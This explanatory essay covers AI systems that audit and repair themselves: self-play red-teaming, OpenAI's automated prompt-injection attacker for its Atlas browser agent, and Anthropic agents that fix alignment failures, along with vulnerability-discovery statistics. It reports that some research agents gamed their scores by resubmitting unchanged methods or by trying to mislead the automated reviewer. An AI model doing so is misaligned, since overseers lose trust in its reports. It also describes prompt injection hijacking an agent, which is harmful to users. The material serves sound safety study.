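In each round, the model first plays an attacker that rewrites a harmful or harmless request, then a defender that answers the rewritten request. Neither role can see the other's private reasoning. A separate model judges whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker earns a reward when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Training updates the model's weights using the results of both roles, so the same process finds weaknesses and repairs them.

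Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible request safely. They assume that a refusal scores 0 and a harmful answer scores less. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some request still produced a harmful answer, the attacker could push that average below 0 by sending only that request. But at an equilibrium neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so no such request exists.

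The proof depends on the judge, because "safe" means only that the judge does not give the answer a negative score. It also applies only to a model that has reached equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one exactly is difficult in practice. The actual training adds other rewards to the simplified game. As with PSRO, a training run that stops improving may have found an equilibrium, or the attacker may have failed to find weaknesses that remain.

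The experiments show that an attacker searches more widely when the defender keeps changing. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Like the KataGo adversaries, an attacker facing a fixed defender can settle on the first method that works.

The wider search also produced a better defence. On one set of disguised harmful requests, a model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 74% of the time before either kind of training. Training on a fixed collection of attacks reduced that to about 51%, and self-play reduced it to 37%. The two methods took the same time on a model with 8 billion parameters, about three and a half hours each.

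The paper's headline claim of reductions of up to 95% comes from the 8-billion-parameter model's results on plain harmful requests, where its failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised requests were much harder, and the model still failed on 21% of one set after training. It also did somewhat worse on a test of ordinary conversation.

Liu and colleagues ran all the tests themselves, but they included three existing automated attack methods: PAIR and AutoDAN, which other researchers had developed, and X-Teaming, which two of Self-RedTeam's developers had worked on. The table shows how often each method succeeded before and after self-play training.

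| Model size (parameters) | X-Teaming, over several messages | PAIR, single message | AutoDAN, single message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 88% → 62% | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% |
| 7 billion | 88% → 80% | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% |
| 14 billion | 76% → 66% | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% |

X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time. Self-RedTeam's training game consists of one request and one answer, so the defender never practiced against an attack spread over a conversation. Libratus had a similar gap when an opponent made a bet that its simplified game did not contain. X-Teaming also used a much more capable model, GPT-4o, to plan its attacks. A small model that audits itself may not be able to generate the attacks a stronger attacker would try.

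The word "online" in the paper's title means that the attacker writes new attacks throughout training, not that the model keeps learning from its users. After training, the model's weights are fixed, like KataGo's, and an attacker with a copy of the model can practise on it.

### An auditor with better access

When a company builds an attacker to test its own AI system, it can give that attacker information that outsiders do not have. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send messages for the user. The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page, email or document. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks.

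Before settling on an attack, the attacking model can try versions of it in a simulator. The simulator returns a record of what the agent would do, including its private reasoning. The attacking model can study why an attempt failed, revise it and try again. In the Go experiments, the attackers could query the same network that the defenders were training, but here the defender has more information than outside attackers because OpenAI does not show the agent's private reasoning to users.

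OpenAI says its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports and could lead the agent through harmful tasks with dozens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it had found and strengthened the safeguards around it. In December 2025 the company said all Atlas users had received the new version. The weights therefore changed between releases, as they do in KataGo's repairs, rather than during use.

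It is hard to judge how much this helped, because OpenAI gives no success rates for attacks before or after the update. Finding new strategies shows that the search was productive, but not how many others remain. A useful test would have measured how often new outside attackers succeeded against each version.

OpenAI says it had been strengthening its defences since long before Atlas launched. Yet Fortune (2025) reported in October, before the December update, that several people had already posted examples of successful prompt injections against Atlas. The company's preparations had left weaknesses that the public could find quickly.

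OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Outside experts went further in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, whose headline quotes a description of the risks as "a feature not a bug". To be useful, a browser agent has to read material written by strangers, any of which may contain instructions.

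OpenAI also recommends limiting what a successful attack can do. Users can keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access, give it narrow instructions, and check the details when it asks them to confirm an email or purchase. These measures can reduce the harm from a weakness that neither the company nor its automated attacker has found.

### Repairing failures that people have defined

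AI agents can also take over the later steps of a repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this at Anthropic. They asked agents based on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model to repair ten known kinds of failure in smaller models. The failures included deception, prompt injection and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

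People had already chosen the failures and the tests that measured them. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on the target model and shared the results. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one processor. At roughly $4 an hour per agent, running all five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training.

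Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score on a test of honesty rises from 0.40 to 0.85, the method has closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. For each failure, the researchers combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 60%. This discourages repairs that work on only one version of a problem.

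The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 79% for prompt injection and 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward, with sycophancy the lowest and reward exploitation the highest of the ten failures. For all ten, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. In simulated conversations with an automated auditing tool, the repaired models behaved better in almost every comparison. When the agents worked with only one test, their repairs did not carry over to other tests, much as training on one adversary did not protect KataGo from the next.

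These tests check whether a repair generalises, but they do not include people trying to break the repaired models. An attacker who adapts to a repair may find cases that a fixed test or a general auditing tool misses. The target models also did not change while in use. Each repair produced a new set of weights, which the researchers then tested.

The agents did better than 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents chose the best of roughly 150 methods for each failure. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. The paper's chart apparently compares the agents' best methods with the average human idea, which widens the difference. Chen and colleagues treat the result mainly as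 evidence that agents can try far more methods than people.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to help repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. The result suggests that an auditor does not always have to be as capable as the system it repairs, at least when it has a good measure of success.

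Agents that work towards a score may also try to raise it without fixing anything. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer or built training data that imitated the tests. None of these methods became a reported result. But the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it might have missed the kinds of cheating that the agents also failed to recognise.

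*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) earlier described another agent that repairs safety failures with little human help, but it too addresses known problems, such as sycophancy and political bias. Finding weaknesses that nobody has defined is a different task. Anthropic has also published work on automated searches for kinds of user request that reliably cause a model to act out of character. Combining such a search with automated repair would come closer to a complete self-audit, although someone would still have to decide what counts as acting out of character.

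Rare failures are harder still. If a model fails in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly found failure into a full test, which agents could use to look for a repair. That could speed up repair once a failure is found, but someone would still have to notice the first examples.

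## Whether repair can outpace discovery

A self-audit can be useful without finding every weakness, as long as the system repairs the important ones before opponents gain much from them. Whether it can do that depends on how fast opponents find weaknesses, how fast the system repairs them, and how much the system's search overlaps with the opponents' search.

### A simple model of the race

As an illustration, suppose a system can repair up to three weaknesses a day, matching the three bet sizes Libratus took on each night. If opponents find two new weaknesses a day, the system repairs both. If they find five, two more stay open every day, and 40 are open after 20 days. A system that repaired weaknesses in the order they were found would then need about two weeks to reach the newest one.

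Some repairs fail, and others fix one weakness but create another, so the number of open weaknesses stays the same. Some repairs fix a weakness and also prevent a share of future finds. The table shows how many weaknesses would be open after 20 days in each case.

| Quality of repairs | Two finds a day | Five finds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every repair works | 0 | 40 |
| One in five fails or creates a new weakness | 0 | 52 |
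| Two in five fail or create a new weakness | 4 | 64 |
| Every repair works and prevents 1% of later finds | 0 | About 16 |

A failure rate near two in five is plausible. In tests on flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, reviewers rejected nearly that share of the Claude Code patches that had passed automatic checks. At that rate, three repairs a day would close fewer than two weaknesses.

Broad repairs make more difference the longer the contest lasts. In the last row of the table, opponents start by finding five weaknesses a day, but after about 17 days they find fewer than three. The backlog then shrinks and disappears before day 40. Libratus's repairs were fairly broad in this sense, while KataGo's early ones were narrow.

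Many software patches also seem to cover little beyond the flaw they fix. *X.js* (2026) examines security advisories for packages on Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript. Almost half of the 2026 advisories concerned a type of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10% in any year through 2024. The later flaw may be in different code, so the earlier patch didn't necessarily fail. The share may have risen because AI tools are finding old flaws that people had overlooked, or because AI-written code is adding new ones.

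### When new weaknesses keep appearing

If a system never changed except for perfect repairs, opponents would eventually run out of weaknesses to find. Real systems gain new ones through updates. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models this for software with a pool of undiscovered flaws:

change in the pool = flaws introduced − flaws found − flaws removed in other ways

The number of finds is proportional to the size of the pool, and AI multiplies the speed of the search.

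Suppose developers introduce ten flaws a month, remove none by accident, and each undiscovered flaw has a 1% chance of being found in a given month. The number of undiscovered flaws settles at 1,000, when people find ten a month, as many as developers add. If AI then makes the search ten times as fast, people find about 100 flaws in the first month. But as the number of undiscovered flaws falls towards 100, the number found each month falls back towards ten.

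In the long run, faster search therefore leaves fewer hidden flaws without adding to the monthly work of repair. The transition is dangerous, because a team that can repair 20 flaws a month, and had spare capacity before the change, would need about seven and a half years to work through the 900 extra finds. An attacker who finds the same flaws can use them immediately.

In software, repair may already be lagging behind discovery. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. A system that keeps retraining itself could have the same problem, since each update that repairs weaknesses may also introduce new ones.

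### One decisive weakness

Counting open weaknesses treats them all as equally bad. A better measure of the damage is

total harm = sum over all weaknesses of (harm per day × days open)

Suppose a system repairs three small weaknesses a day for 20 days. Each is open for one day and costs $1,000, so together they cost $60,000. During the same period, one weakness that costs $100,000 a day goes unnoticed for ten days and costs $1 million. Despite 60 quick repairs, most of the system's losses come from the one weakness it missed.

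Repairing the worst weaknesses first would help, but the system has to know which they are. Libratus's nightly ranking, for example, did not measure how much each bet had cost. Repair also cannot help if the first use of an exploit ends the contest.

### The weaknesses an audit misses

Suppose a self-audit has removed 95% of a system's original weaknesses, and an opponent independently draws 20 from the original set. Each draw has a 95% chance of being a weakness that the system has already repaired. The chance that at least one still works is

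1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If the audit has removed 99%, the chance is still about 18%. To bring it down to 1%, the audit would have to remove about 99.95%.

This calculation holds only if the opponent's draws are unrelated to the audit. Suppose a system has 900 obvious weaknesses and 100 obscure ones, and the audit removes all the obvious ones and half the obscure ones, again 95% of the total. An opponent who searches where the auditor did and finds only obvious weaknesses has no working exploit, while one who draws 20 obscure weaknesses almost certainly has at least one. Even a single obscure weakness has a 50% chance of working.

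The defender therefore benefits when the auditor and the opponent tend to find the same weaknesses. But an opponent who knows the auditor's habits can look elsewhere. The overall percentage of weaknesses removed doesn't show which of these two kinds of opponent the system can withstand.

### Paddy and Brian

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson (2001) used a similar calculation to argue that attackers of large computer systems have a built-in advantage. He imagined an operating system with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of researchers and 10 million hours of testing a year.

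On these figures, Paddy should find one bug in his first year. Brian should find 10,000, but that is 1% of the total, so there is only about a 1% chance that he has found Paddy's bug. Anderson says Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance, which doesn't match the hours Anderson states. The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's point. Brian would need nearly 700 million hours to have an even chance of finding Paddy's bug.

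Brian also has to get someone to fix the bugs he finds. Anderson jokes that Brian would send Microsoft so many reports that the company would start ignoring him.

Anderson considers three ways Brian might overcome Paddy's advantage. The first is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, so Paddy needs 100 times as much testing. But Paddy could get it by recruiting helpers or trading with other attackers, and Brian would still have found only about 1% of the bugs that matter. The second, more promising, is to remove a whole class of bugs with a single change, such as a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program). The third is to keep the security-critical part of the system small enough for Brian to check all of it.

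The second escape is the one KataGo's developers would need, so that a single repair covered every version of the cyclic attack.

Anderson's calculation also treats every bug as equally hard to find. In practice, some are much easier to find than others, and Brian's enormous effort would probably remove those first, leaving Paddy to find a harder one. The size of Paddy's advantage depends on how often two people searching separately find the same bug, which researchers have tried to measure.

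### Does finding flaws use them up?

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether finding and publishing software flaws made programs safer. He assumed that people find flaws in random order, because different researchers examine different parts of a program. If the supply of flaws in a given release were running out, people should find new ones more slowly as the release aged.

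He found little sign of that. The rate at which flaws were found showed no clear decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group declined significantly. Combining all the data biased the estimate towards a decline, and even then it took about two and a half years to find half the flaws. The most severe flaws disappeared slightly more slowly than the rest.

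Publishing a flaw lets attackers use it against people who have not installed the patch. Rescorla therefore argued that disclosure reduces harm only if

p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

Here p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, private harm comes from secret use of the flaw, and public harm comes from attacks after publication. If private harm is 50 and public harm is 100, disclosure reduces expected harm only when p is above two thirds.

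This argument is weaker for an AI system that runs on its maker's own servers. The company can repair it for everyone without publishing the flaw, so public harm is close to zero. Leaving aside the cost of the work, the repair is then justified by almost any chance that an attacker would find the flaw. Rescorla notes that private repairs change the calculation. He also says that his data were poor and that his argument does not apply to research on new classes of flaw or on ways to find flaws automatically.

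In 2004, before the paper appeared in its final form, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list to Rescorla's assumption that bugs are found in random order. He said that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) challenged him with data on both points. In Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, just under 8% of flaws had more than one credited finder. Ozment also estimated that the supply of flaws in the operating system OpenBSD was shrinking. In a note added to the paper later, he reported that a larger data set still showed a decline, but it started later and was slower than he had predicted.

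### How often two searches find the same flaw

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw with no public patch. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had kept many of them secret between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock. In a presentation of the work, Ablon also gives figures of 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

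These figures measure how often a secret flaw became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, on how the US government decides whether to disclose flaws, points out that critics of secrecy worry more that another attacker will find the same flaw and also keep it secret. RAND had data from only one secret collection, so it could not measure how much two collections overlap.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead counted how often different parties reported the same flaw. In more than 2,600 records, this happened for 12.7% of flaws. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The first version of the study had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox because it counted some automatically generated duplicates and repeated reports from the same person.

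The two studies don't contradict each other. Companies pay outsiders to search products like Chrome, so many people look at the same code at once. The group in the RAND study was looking for flaws it could use and keep. In both cases, most of the flaws found were not duplicates. If defenders had a 12.7% chance of having already found each of an attacker's 20 flaws, about 17 would still work. A thorough audit by the system's own makers should do better, but reaching 95% would take a very different kind of search.

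The timing of rediscovery supports Simon's view that searches are correlated. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second reports came within a month of the first. Herr and his co-authors also mention Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other. New tools or fresh attention may lead several people to the same flaw at about the same time. A defender who has just found a weakness therefore has reason to repair it quickly, even if nobody else had found it for years.

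AI could make attackers' and defenders' searches more alike, especially if both use the same models. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI models could find real flaws that other AI systems had already discovered. Together, the models rediscovered most of the flaws, but no single run did. Four runs of a model found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one run. Spreading the runs across different models worked even better, because the models' blind spots only partly overlapped. A defender who audits a system once with one model would therefore leave flaws that an attacker could find by running the same model again or trying a different one.

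The models in this test had an advantage because the researchers gave them the files containing the flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the same advantage on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, but the results were much weaker. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The published evidence doesn't show whether Mythos did better because it was more capable, had better tools or searched for longer. The test was also small, and newer models may do better.

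AI searches may also tend to find the same kinds of flaw. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) identifies types that suit AI discovery, such as memory errors that an automatic checker can confirm. These types made up 17.3% of the flaws published between January 2024 and September 2026. At companies in Project Glasswing, which gives selected firms access to a frontier AI model for defence, the share was 36.3%. An AI audit that focused on such flaws could remove most of them and still leave the majority of weaknesses in place, like the audit that removed every obvious weakness but missed half of the obscure ones.

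### Saving an exploit

In the simple model, the system learns of each weakness when an opponent finds it. But a patient opponent can keep the discovery secret and wait for a valuable moment to use it. A defence that learns from observed attacks then has no example until the exploit has worked.

Attackers often have a strong motive to keep a flaw secret. Anderson imagines an American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 500 million people in Europe and Japan. The agency would also get credit for its successful operations, while it might never learn of foreign attacks that a report would have prevented.

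Software exploits in the RAND data lasted 6.9 years on average after the group discovered the flaw, and the group typically took only 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The Intercept (2017) reports that a patch or upgrade made about a quarter of the exploits useless in less than 18 months, while about a quarter lasted a decade or more. The researchers found no feature that predicted which exploits would last, and severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones.

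Better defensive search would make it riskier for attackers to save exploits for later. If others found secret flaws ten times as fast as in the RAND data, an attacker would have about a 44% chance of losing a given exploit within a year, up from 5.7%. But an attacker who had saved five would still have about a 98% chance of having at least one left after a year, if the losses were independent. A repair that removed a whole class of weakness could eliminate all five at once.

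### What favours a system that repairs itself

People who take hope from the Go results expect superhuman systems to keep weaknesses that humans can use. Others expect such systems to repair their weaknesses before people can find them. There are good reasons for the second view, starting with speed. An AI system can work on repairs day and night, and the AI Cyber Challenge showed that software can write some patches within an hour.

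Faster repair helps only after the system has noticed the weakness. If noticing takes 30 days and repair takes two, cutting the repair to an hour reduces the time the weakness stays open by only about 6%. A self-audit avoids the delay in noticing for the weaknesses it finds.

Running many copies of an AI system helps a company notice exploits, because an attack on any copy can reveal a weakness in all of them. The company can then repair every copy faster than a human champion could teach the same lesson to as many colleagues. Suppose it runs 1,000 copies, an opponent uses an exploit once a day against a random copy, and the company notices 1% of successful uses. The exploit lasts for about 100 uses on average, so the company repairs most copies before the opponent uses it on them.

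But copies also share their weaknesses, so the opponent could use the same exploit against all 1,000 at once, before the company notices anything. Repairs also spread more slowly when the copies run on customers' own computers. In large organisations, a patch for such software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

A company can also hide its system and limit how often outsiders use it. Doing both would have seriously hindered the Go attack, which took about a million training games to find. Keeping the weights secret would not have been enough alone, because the adversary only needed to query the network.

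Hiding a system doesn't stop attackers from practising on a similar one. An adversary trained to beat KataGo also beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games. At that rate, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 72% of the time. A single success matters little in an ordinary Go match, but it could be enough to break into a computer network. About 19 of the 20 attempts would fail, though, which would give a watchful defender a chance to respond before one succeeds. Hiding a system therefore works best when somebody is also looking for failed attacks.

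Having only a few trials can also hurt the system. An opponent who prepares outside the contest may need only one attempt, while a system that learns from its opponents gets too few rounds for guarantees like those of the Hedge algorithm to be of much use.

### What favours its opponents

Offline practice removes the main advantage of adaptation, because a copy doesn't learn from the attacks that an opponent tries on it. But a stolen copy goes out of date, and an attack prepared on it would probably fail if the defender had since repaired that kind of weakness, as earlier attacks did in the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran. Ordinary updates offer less protection because they may not affect the weakness the opponent plans to use, as when KataGo's updates left its blind spot for rings in place.

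Faster repair does little against an exploit that an opponent has found but is saving for later. The system's makers can search for it, remove whole classes of weakness, or limit the damage one failure can do. They can also make updates that might break exploits they don't know about, although each update risks adding new weaknesses.

Both sides can use AI to search for flaws. The makers can inspect the system's internal reasoning and start before release. If both sides use the same model, the makers can also run it many more times. Suppose each run finds 30% of the flaws the model can find, and the misses are random. Four runs would leave about 24% of those flaws undiscovered, while 20 runs would leave less than 0.1%. An attacker would then do better to use a different model, or to combine one with an expert who has an unusual idea.

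Anderson's argument still holds with AI, because the makers still have to find and repair nearly everything that matters. AI changes how many hours each side can search, and the makers gain most if they can use those hours for repairs that cover whole classes of attack.

### Which human wins needed a computer

Kellin Pelrine's wins against KataGo, Leela Zero and the vision-transformer program all used an exploit that a program had found. Other people who have beaten Go programs with cyclic attacks also took up the method after it was published. According to the researchers, one user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have matched Pelrine's win against KataGo with a nine-stone handicap.

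Commenters on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* disagreed about whether this made the wins less human. The explainer's author compared it to using a computer, a friend or an opening book to prepare for a chess match. A player wins by knowing something the opponent doesn't, and the source of that knowledge doesn't change the result. That is a reasonable way to judge the games, but it doesn't show that people could have found the weakness by themselves.

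Humans have won some games without any reported help of this kind, including the ten-game streak against OpenAI Five, Ryan Li's win over the vision transformer and Shin Jin-seo's handicap wins over KataGo in 2026.

The researchers behind the Go attack say people also had earlier ways to beat strong programs, such as finding a game that a program had lost and replaying the key moves. That works only if the program responds the same way each time, so a program could defeat it by varying its moves. The cyclic attack doesn't rely on replaying specific moves, and as far as the researchers know, it was the first such exploit to win consistently against top programs that searched deeply.
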